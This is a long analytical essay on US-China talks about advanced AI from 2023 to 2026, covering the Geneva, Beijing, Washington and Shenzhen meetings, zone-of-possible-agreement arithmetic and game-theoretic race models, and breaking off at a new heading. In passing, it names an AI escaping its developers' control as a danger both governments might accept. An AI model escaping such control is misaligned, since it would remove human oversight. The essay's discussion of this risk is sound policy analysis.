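# US-China Negotiations on Advanced AI: Whether a Deal Is Possible and Why Many Policymakers Dismiss Talks

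## The US-China talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments have talked intermittently about artificial intelligence since November 2023, when the subject first appeared among the results of a meeting between their presidents. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, but the two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risks for about two years. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks. Their governments have since agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have signed no treaty on AI, and neither has accepted a limit on the AI systems it may build.

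Much of the discussion concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example from the spring of 2026 is Mythos, which the American company Anthropic withheld from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. Training and running such models takes large amounts of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. The US limits China's access to compute through export controls, which restrict the sale or remote use of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the best AI chip that Chinese companies could buy from the American designer Nvidia in November 2026 was the H200, a second-tier product, and they needed a US licence to buy it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips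 in data centres outside China.

Compute largely explains why the United States and China dominate AI, since few other countries can bring together the chips, capital and engineers. The United States leads in compute, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". The gap in AI as a whole looks smaller. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the autumn that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Trump ranks the United States first and China second, with nobody else near them (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argued that only China and the United States could push the world towards an effective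 system of AI rules.

Experts and former officials from the two countries also meet in Track 2 dialogues, where they can try out ideas but cannot speak for their governments or commit them to anything. Official contacts, which diplomats call Track 1, are much less common.

### Woodside and Geneva, 2023 to 2024

President Joe Biden met Xi at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Biden announced afterwards that the two countries would restart contact between their militaries, cooperate against the drug trade, and "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues" in AI. Breaking Defense reported at the time that he did not elaborate on the AI discussions. The announcement was much less than some had forecast. Days before the meeting, the *South China Morning Post* had reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear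 warheads. Neither Biden's remarks nor the White House's published summary of the meeting linked AI to nuclear weapons.

The promised meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts who wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, considers the meeting a failure. His account explains why there was no second meeting even though both presidents had endorsed the first, but it comes from Washington, and a Chinese participant might describe the delegations differently.

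*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI policy, gives a more favorable account of the Geneva session. It credits the session with leading to Biden and Xi's statement in Lima later in 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Beyond the order of events, the article gives no evidence that the experts' discussion shaped what the presidents agreed six months later.

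### The gap, Busan and the Beijing summit

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that October. The follow-up was about trade. In December 2025 Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer held a video call with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng about carrying out the presidents' agreements, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). AI came up around those talks mainly as a question of chip sales. The US chipmaker AMD had licences to ship certain chips to China and was prepared to pay the US government 15 percent on them, while Nvidia was lobbying for looser controls. Busan matters to the AI talks mainly because the officials who handled the follow-up later took on AI as well.

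The freeze ended at the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026, where Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue between their governments on AI. Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed the agreement five days later, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The two governments agreed to talk even though the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. Bessent thought that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin.

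### New York and Washington, September 2026

He Lifeng and Bessent held the first session in New York on 20 September, days before Xi arrived in Washington on a state visit. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) described it as a meeting of economic officials who discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and treated it as part of their eighth round of trade consultations. The agenda also included tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils.

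The delegations are therefore quite different from those in Geneva. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, and Vice Premier He leads for Beijing on economic and trade affairs. Both are senior enough to settle matters that a technical expert or a mid-level diplomat would have to refer home. They also handle the chip dispute. Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on remote access to chips, the latest restriction, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Vice Premier He's team used a call on 6 November to express "serious concern" about US trade restrictions, and the readout in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not mention AI. In Geneva, one delegation came to discuss safety and the other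 to discuss chips. Now that the same two men handle both subjects, it is easier to trade one against the other, but also easier for a quarrel over chips to stall the talks on safety.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, observed that the visit had ended without a formal AI agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) gives the fullest early assessment. Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet, and the Chinese government issued its own account the next day. Both announced a standing AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

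### "Super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence"

The two September announcements use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House wrote of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Trump administration had adopted the term that month under an executive order, and uses it for everything that others call AI. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a still-hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in every field.

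Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency's report of the Washington outcome, uses only that term. Two days later Guo spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology worldwide (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Some of Washington's partners have kept the old name too. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November, they added a footnote saying that some signers call the technology artificial intelligence (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). The difference matters little while the two governments are only talking, but an agreement with obligations would have to define which systems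 it covers, and basing that definition on "SI" would be confusing.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the next meeting would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The new chip rule was three days old, and Beijing had already threatened countermeasures.

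The two presidents and Russia's Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration that day. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) lists four numbered points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risk, and none concerns AI. The omission is weak evidence about what Washington and Beijing would sign on their own, because Russia was also a party.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". In September he had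 been reluctant to add any guardrails, for fear of losing the American lead.

Side by side, the two governments' accounts of the three summits of 2026 look like this:

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Spoken. Bessent described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as The Straits Times reported. | Official briefing. Guo announced an intergovernmental dialogue and called for joint work on the "development and governance of AI". |
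| Washington, September | Written. The White House announced an SI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November, and a channel for SI incidents, as Berkowitz reported. | Written. Xinhua announced an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents. |
| Shenzhen, November | Spoken. Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Mint reported. | Written. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. |

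September was the only time both governments published accounts that match on substance, so the September commitments can count as agreed between them. In May and November, the specific American claims came from Bessent's television interviews, and the Chinese wording was broader. In the Shenzhen accounts, Xi's sentence, as Global Times (2026) carried it, is about all AI and what the two countries should do in future, while Bessent's is about military decisions only and a commitment the presidents had already made. A Chinese official could affirm Xi's sentence without accepting Bessent's. The public record does not settle whether Xi agreed in private to more than Beijing published or Bessent described a general exchange in firmer language than it deserved. For now, the Shenzhen understanding rests on an American account that the Chinese readout does not contradict.

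### The November session and the Miami summit

Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether they held one. According to VOA's October report, it was expected around or during the APEC summit, so either side could count the Shenzhen meeting itself, but there are signs that they planned a separate session. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations. UDN is the only source for that date. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still gave November as the date for the next dialogue, but it was recounting the September agreement and may not reflect later plans. Neither government appears to have published a readout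 of a session on the 27th, which leaves New York as the only working session of the new dialogue that both have acknowledged.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing said after the Shenzhen meeting that a key test would be whether the presidents' agreements turn into working arrangements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, their fourth meeting of 2026. Neither government seems to have announced an AI item for it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (3 December 2026) describes growing contact between the two militaries and slow work on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but does not mention AI. Unlike the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, the AI dialogue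 has no deadline.

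## What a zone of possible agreement is and how to test for one

The US and Chinese governments have reason to sign an agreement on AI only if its terms leave each of them better off than it expects to be without one. The set of terms that meets this condition is the zone of possible agreement, and it may be empty. *Is a Nuclear Deal with Iran Possible?* (Sebenius and Singh, 2012) explains the idea with a house sale. A buyer can pay at most $400,000. If the owner cares only about price and already has a firm offer of $500,000, the buyer can't get the house, however well they bargain. If the rival offer is $375,000, any price between $375,000 and $400,000 suits both of them, though they may still bargain badly and fail to agree.

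The rival offer is the owner's alternative to agreement, which is what a party expects to get if there is no deal. Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton made the idea famous in *Getting to Yes* as the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA. *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) traces it to the "disagreement points" of game theory. A party's alternative determines its reservation point, the worst terms it would accept. Howard Raiffa worked out the mathematics of the zone in a 1982 book, according to Think Insights' *The ZOPA Strategy*, and *The Manager as Negotiator* (Lax and Sebenius, 1986) brought this kind of analysis to a wider audience. *More Terms in Negotiation* (Rowe) notes that the distance between two reservation points can be negative, and then the parties can't settle until at least one of the points moves.

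Popular guides often describe a party's alternative to an agreement as whatever it can get without the other side. Sebenius thinks this misleads parties who will still have to deal with each other if talks fail, such as a dockworkers' union and the shipping companies that depend on it. The same is true of the United States and China. If they fail to agree, each will keep developing AI alongside a rival doing the same, and a catastrophe caused by either could harm both. Each government therefore has to forecast the other's progress as well as its own to estimate its alternative.

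The test applies to one proposal at a time, not to "AI" in general, because proposals differ in what a government gives up by agreeing and in what it faces without a deal. A government would give up little by promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but it could give up a great deal by accepting a cap on the size of training runs. The two governments may therefore have a zone of possible agreement on the promise and none on the cap.

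### A worked example

Suppose that winning the race to advanced AI is worth 100 to either country, and that losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Racing carries a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe for both countries. Otherwise, the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning and China has a 30 percent chance. The alternative to agreement is then worth 56 to the United States (80 percent of 70) and 24 to China (80 percent of 30).

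Now suppose that a deal would cut the risk to 5 percent, leaving an expected 95 to divide, and that monitoring would reduce each side's payoff by 5. The shares represent the terms of the deal, such as how much compute each country may run or how large a lead the United States keeps. The United States needs at least 61, which is its 56 plus the 5 lost to monitoring. China needs at least 29, so it will concede no more than 66. Any American share between 61 and 66 is therefore acceptable to both.

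The zone is 5 wide because a deal leaves the two countries 85 to share (95 minus 10 for monitoring), while racing leaves them 80. With monitoring at 10, a deal that carries a 5 percent risk is worth having only if racing carries a risk above 15 percent.

Optimism about winning the race can eliminate the zone of possible agreement. If the United States believes it would win 80 percent of the time, it needs a share of at least 69, while a China that believes it would win 40 percent of the time will concede only 58. No division satisfies both governments, even though both accept that racing is dangerous and that the deal is safer. The zone disappears with much less disagreement than this, once the two estimates add up to more than about 106 percent.

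The zone of possible agreement also disappears when racing carries little risk. If racing carries a 2 percent risk and a deal 1 percent, the deal saves 1 unit of value but monitoring uses up 10. The United States would need 73.6 of the 99 units left after the deal's 1 percent risk, and China would concede only 64.6. More trust between the governments would not help unless it also reduced the loss from monitoring, because this deal destroys more value than it protects.

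A zone of possible agreement can exist even if the two governments disagree about the danger. Suppose the United States still puts the risk of racing at 20 percent while China puts it at 5 percent, no higher than under the deal. The value of China's alternative rises to 28.5, so China will concede up to 61.5. The zone shrinks to half a point but does not disappear. China would accept a deal that it believed made nobody safer, because the United States valued the extra safety enough to make concessions for it.

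The arithmetic resembles a well-known argument about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two parties dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the full amount. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost A and its opponent *a* and *b* as fractions of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Fearon proves that such a range exists under fairly mild assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, the states are not risk-seeking, and they can divide what they are fighting over.

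That guarantee does not extend to AI. In Fearon's model, war only destroys value and carrying out a settlement involves no losses. An AI race may produce things that both countries want, such as new medicines, and restraint would delay them. An agreement also needs monitoring, which costs money and may expose secrets. Anyone who claims that the two governments have a zone of possible agreement on a given AI proposal has to show that the danger it removes outweighs the delayed benefits, the expense of monitoring and the risk to secrets.

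### Why a zone can exist without a deal

Fearon gives three possible explanations for why states fight when both would prefer some settlement. The first he develops is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they can gain by exaggerating both. In the example, American negotiators might insist on 69 when they would accept 61. Chinese negotiators, expecting a bluff, might hold out for a deal the Americans really would refuse. Neither side can convince the other just by telling the truth, since a bluffer would say the same thing.

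Private information also explains how rational governments could both be optimistic. Fearon argues that two rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of who would win. If they keep disagreeing, either one knows something the other does not, or someone has misjudged the odds because of emotion or the difficulty of the forecast. In the example, the zone is empty if we use the governments' own estimates of 80 and 40 percent. Fearon would add that only one set of odds can be correct, and that a deal still exists under those odds. Better evidence about each other's programs could help the governments see this, but AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, and a government that is behind has little wish to prove it.

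A commitment problem is harder to resolve through talks. Both sides prefer a deal, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state might accept peace if its rising rival could promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court can enforce that promise. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces preventive war and pre-emptive attack to a common mechanism. Agreements on frontier AI seem especially prone to this problem because a government that gained a large lead under one might no longer need to honor it.

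Fearon's remaining answer is indivisibility, meaning that some disputes seem to allow only a few outcomes, none of which may fall inside the zone. His example is the dispute over the Spanish throne that preceded the Franco-Prussian War, since only one prince could take the throne. He finds this the least convincing of the three answers, because states can usually add money or other issues to even out a bargain, and he suspects that when they don't, domestic politics is usually the reason. Powell goes further and argues that supposedly indivisible stakes are better understood as commitment problems. Negotiators on AI would have plenty to divide, including chips, model access and the timing of releases, so indivisibility is probably the smallest of the three obstacles.

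### Deadlock, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Much of the argument over AI agreements is about which simple game the race resembles. In each game below, two governments choose separately whether to hold back or race. The games differ only in how the governments rank the four possible outcomes.

| Game | Each government's ranking, best to worst | Is there a zone for mutual restraint? |
|---|---|---|
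| Deadlock | Racing alone; both racing; both holding back; holding back alone | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Racing alone; both holding back; both racing; holding back alone | Yes, but each gains by cheating |
| Stag hunt | Both holding back; racing alone; both racing; holding back alone | Yes, and each complies if it expects the other to |

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts illustrative numbers on the prisoner's dilemma. If one country advances while its rival pauses, it gets a payoff of 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If both pause, each gets 2.5, and if both advance, each gets 1.0. Each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so without an agreement both advance, and each ends up 1.5 worse off than if both had paused.

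Monitoring lowers the expected payoff from cheating. In Gan's model, if a country's rival detects its secret advance in time, the rival resumes too, and the cheater loses its head start and gets only 1.0, the payoff of an open race. At about a 32 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth roughly 2.5 on average, the same as complying, and above that complying is worth more. This comparison leaves out the burden of monitoring, which each country bears whether it cheats or not. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still deter them. The 32 percent figure depends entirely on the assumed payoffs, and Gan acknowledges having no evidence for some of the values behind them. Deterrence is also a weaker standard than security, since a government that cheated anyway at that detection rate would succeed about two times in three.

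In a stag hunt, a government that expects its rival to hold back wants to hold back as well. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this game a "trust dilemma" and argues that it fits a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because of the dangers of the race. A prisoner's dilemma has one stable outcome, in which both governments race. In a stag hunt, it is also stable, and better for both, if they both hold back. They race only if each expects the other to, and diplomacy can try to change that expectation. Gan's monitored agreement has the same two stable outcomes, so good monitoring turns a prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt.

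A modest change in assumptions can turn the race from one game into another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the assumed value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation and deterrence both reduce the dangers, and this makes the race a stag hunt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts with a Deadlock, where two unsafe developers earn 2 each in a single round and two safe ones earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two developers who always play safe expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 each, before accounting for the chance that accumulated risk wipes out their winnings. If that chance is above about 13 percent, mutual restraint is the better joint outcome. Each developer is still tempted to be unsafe in any given round, so the higher risk gives them a reason to make a deal but no way to enforce it.

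Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and vary how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win. When both states think a catastrophe would be bearable, both race. As they come to see it as worse, there can be a range where both would pause if they trusted each other, and eventually one where each pauses whatever the other does. In another range, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. A race is more likely when the rivals are nearly equal, and a pause is easier to sustain when coming first brings a smaller benefit.

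The model shows that self-interest need not lead to a race, but it cannot show which region Washington and Beijing are in. Roussel and colleagues rely largely on open letters and opinion polls for evidence that concern is rising, and these are an uncertain guide to what the two leaders believe. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

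*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where the players can change speed at any time. Two firms develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. Low risk leads to racing, while high risk rules out endless racing and supports pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. At intermediate risk, either can persist because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

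The firms in that model slow down without signing anything, which suggests that a more frightening race does not always make an agreement more valuable, contrary to the usual view. If each government were alarmed enough to slow down by itself, a treaty would add less, because both would already show some restraint without one. Negotiation helps most when both governments would accept a slower pace but neither would choose it alone.

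### What widens a zone

Side payments help when none of the available terms gives both sides an acceptable share. Suppose the only workable versions of the deal in the example give the United States either 75 of the 95, which China rejects, or 55, which the United States rejects. If the United States took 75 and gave China something worth between 9 and 14, it would keep 61 to 66, and both sides could accept. Fearon points out that states have often settled matters this way, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Side payments cannot make a deal acceptable to both sides if it is worth less in total than the race, because they only move value from one side to the other.

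Linking issues can add value when the two sides care about them to different degrees. Sebenius, in *Negotiation arithmetic*, used a range of international cases to show that adding or removing issues can create or enlarge a zone. In the optimistic version of the example, the United States needed 69 and China would concede only 58. Suppose the Americans add a trade concession worth 3 to them and 15 to China. They now need 72, China will concede up to 73, and a narrow zone opens. But a trade dispute can then bring down the AI agreement too.

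Lowering the cost of monitoring widens the zone at both ends. If monitoring cost each side 2 points in the original example, both sides would accept any American share from 58 to 69, making the zone 11 points wide instead of 5. In the low-risk version, monitoring would have to cost each side less than half a point for a zone to exist. Gan finds that the cost of monitoring has a similar effect in a model where growing compute gradually shortens the time a country has to respond to a secret advance. Halving the cost extends the period in which a pause can hold from about 19 months to 32, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start.

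Sebenius and Singh recommended opening a zone of possible agreement with Iran partly by making its no-deal option worse. In the example, the same approach works with China if a measure hurts China without helping the United States win. A measure that only changes the odds of winning shifts the zone without widening it, provided both governments accept the new odds. If export controls cut China's chance of victory from 30 to 20 percent, for instance, the zone moves from 61–66 to 69–74, and the United States gets better terms. If China does not accept that its chances have fallen, the United States asks for more, China concedes no more than before, and the zone disappears.

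### What a failed negotiation proves

When talks collapse, we can be certain only that at least one side rejected the terms on offer at the time. Sebenius distinguishes between a tactical "no", a final "no", and a "no" that buys time to improve one's position away from the table, but all three look much the same to the other side. Negotiators may also lack the final say. Sebenius and Singh recall that in October 2009, Iranian negotiators in Vienna appeared to accept a nuclear fuel swap, which leaders in Tehran then rejected. The 2024 Geneva meeting on AI is even weaker evidence that no deal is possible. If Singer is right that the two delegations came to discuss different subjects, they hardly tested whether any particular bargain would suit both.

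A refusal is stronger evidence that no zone of possible agreement exists when the offer was specific, monitoring was affordable, and the side making the offer had tried adding payments or other issues. Several refusals under those conditions would be good evidence that no zone exists for that kind of proposal, at least while both governments keep their current view of the risks. They would not show that other kinds of proposal would fail.

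The debate over a nuclear deal with Iran shows that even specialists find it hard to judge whether a zone exists. Sebenius and Singh concluded in 2012 that one probably did not, assuming that Tehran strongly wanted a nuclear weapon and expected to get one, or come close, if it proceeded cautiously. Pillar and Robert Reardon debated this conclusion with them in letters published in 2013. Pillar doubted that Iran wanted a weapon so badly and noted that the powers negotiating with it had offered almost no relief from sanctions. He wrote that judging the zone from existing offers alone merely restates the fact that nobody has reached a deal. Reardon added that negotiating can itself change what the parties want, so a small agreement that builds trust may create a zone for a larger one.

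Sebenius and Singh replied that their method could accommodate other views of Iran's aims, though they doubted that either side's preferences would change much in the time available. The dispute was mostly about the test's inputs. Iran and the six powers reached a framework agreement in 2015, after sanctions had tightened and the powers had begun offering serious relief, so both camps in the dispute could find support in the outcome.

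## What Washington and Beijing want and what each refuses

Neither government has disclosed the worst terms on AI that it would accept, and neither has a reason to. We have to estimate these reservation points from what officials say and what their governments do. Public refusals are weak evidence, because a government that would accept a limit may get better terms by denying that it would. Actions that require a government to give something up are stronger evidence, and so are reversals. Trump resisted guardrails in September but announced "joint guardrails" with Xi in November, so at least one of his refusals was not final.

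### The United States

American officials seem to want to keep their lead in AI more than they want anything China could offer in talks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out to "achieve global dominance", according to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", Frudd reported. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. In November he called American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in attacks, according to The Straits Times. If Trump and Bessent mean this, they would rather have no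 agreement than one they expected to help China catch up.

Trump has also resisted calls to slow AI down. Hours before his talks with Xi in September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026; Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology (Stan, 2026).

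On November 19th Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He then met Xi and told Fox News that the two of them would work together on "reasonable regulations". These remarks are consistent if Trump objects to international control more than to regulation, and his administration's willingness to restrict American labs on its own authority supports that reading. Earlier in the year it used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank in Washington, calls the result a secret, de facto licensing system.

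His other condition is that rules must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value", which suggests that he might accept a shared testing standard but would refuse a cap on the size of training runs. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the "joint guardrails" would contain, their timing or how they would apply. He announced them after a run of technology outages led him to replace the White House's cyber director, so he may have been responding to a bad month at home without having changed his view of the risks.

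Washington's requests to Beijing are much narrower than what AI safety campaigners want. The Fudan researchers point out that Bessent's focus on non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal hackers, gives both governments a common enemy without restricting their own conduct. According to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress, American officials suggested before the New York session that labs in both countries could "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. At the session, they proposed that the two governments notify each other of threats. None of these proposals would slow an American lab, so the United States would give up very little if China accepted them.

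### Where American officials disagree

Bessent leads the AI dialogue. The Los Angeles Times describes him as a cautious voice on AI in a divided team and says he favors modest, voluntary guardrails. He is also one of the administration's hawks on chips. In November he complained publicly that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored selling American chips to China, and WGCU reports that Trump has acknowledged both men's views. When an interviewer later asked Bessent about the split, he said everyone was committed to following the president's instructions.

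Secretary of State Marco Rubio has accepted Trump's decision to sell China some chips, but told NBC News it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. In September, Greer, the trade representative, called the advanced chips that need export licences "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the negotiations (ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*).

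Trump's position falls between those of his officials. After Shenzhen he said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would be content with none, though he added that China would then make its own. He also suggested that Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips could be sold there in two or three years, once better ones exist. Washington therefore seems to insist on keeping a lead in chips rather than on withholding any particular product, and to be willing to sell chips it has already surpassed.

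Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, warns against sorting American departments into hawks and doves. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, she says that defence and intelligence officials plan for the worst case, while the Commerce Department has to weigh security against the loss of foreign markets. In her view, they agree on competing with China but disagree about how to do it and how much to sacrifice. If a different official won the argument over chips, the minimum terms Washington would accept on chips in a negotiation could therefore change without its terms on other issues changing.

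### China

Beijing has been clearer about what it refuses than about what it wants. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, concedes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that her government has not yet published a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue.

Xi's main demand is that AI stay "always under human control". He devoted one of the four parts of his July speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to safety, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He made the same demand at the White House in September. According to China's account of that meeting, which Stan quotes, he also said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". The last part sounds like a complaint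 about export controls, so Xi may see American restrictions as an obstacle to the cooperation he wants.

The Chinese Communist Party also has a selfish reason to want AI under control. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders worry less about their own labs, which they think they can manage, than about an American lab rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from investors, though it infers this without any inside account of their thinking. If the think tank is right, Beijing would gain from American restraint even if it never fully trusted American motives.

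The most specific Chinese terms came from a social media account called Yuyuantantian. The state broadcaster CCTV runs or is affiliated with the account, which often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). On 30 August, three weeks before the New York session, the account set two conditions for "substantive" talks. One was that the two sides jointly separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition". The other was that the United States first prove that its rules bind its own companies, by investigating them, publishing the rules they use to identify misuse and submitting them to outside audits. Most of the post attacked Anthropic, which it accused of covertly monitoring users.

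Separating threats from competition would be hard because Washington treats much of the competition as a threat. American officials defend export controls on security grounds, so if the two governments had to define a security threat, Beijing could use the safety talks to challenge those controls. A narrow definition would avoid this by covering only a few dangers that both governments accept, such as an AI that escapes its developers' control. The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition and widening it later.

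The think tank also argues that the United States has mostly met the condition about American companies. It points to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general, and an Illinois law that requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. A Chinese official could fairly answer that the federal rules are secret, the audits are more than a year away, and one state's law does not bind Washington. American officials could reply that they apply more restrictions to American models than to Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

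The New York session went ahead although the United States had not publicly met either condition. Beijing was therefore willing to talk on easier terms than those in the post, though it may still insist on both conditions before it accepts any obligations. Its objection to rules written by others also seems likely to last. The post described American proposals as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai made a similar point in May, when she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into American compliance frameworks.

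Trump similarly rejects "globalist" control. Both governments might therefore prefer parallel promises, which each would enforce on its own companies, to a common regulator. Such promises would respect both refusals but make it harder for each side to know what the other was doing.

### Limits, open models and a world organization

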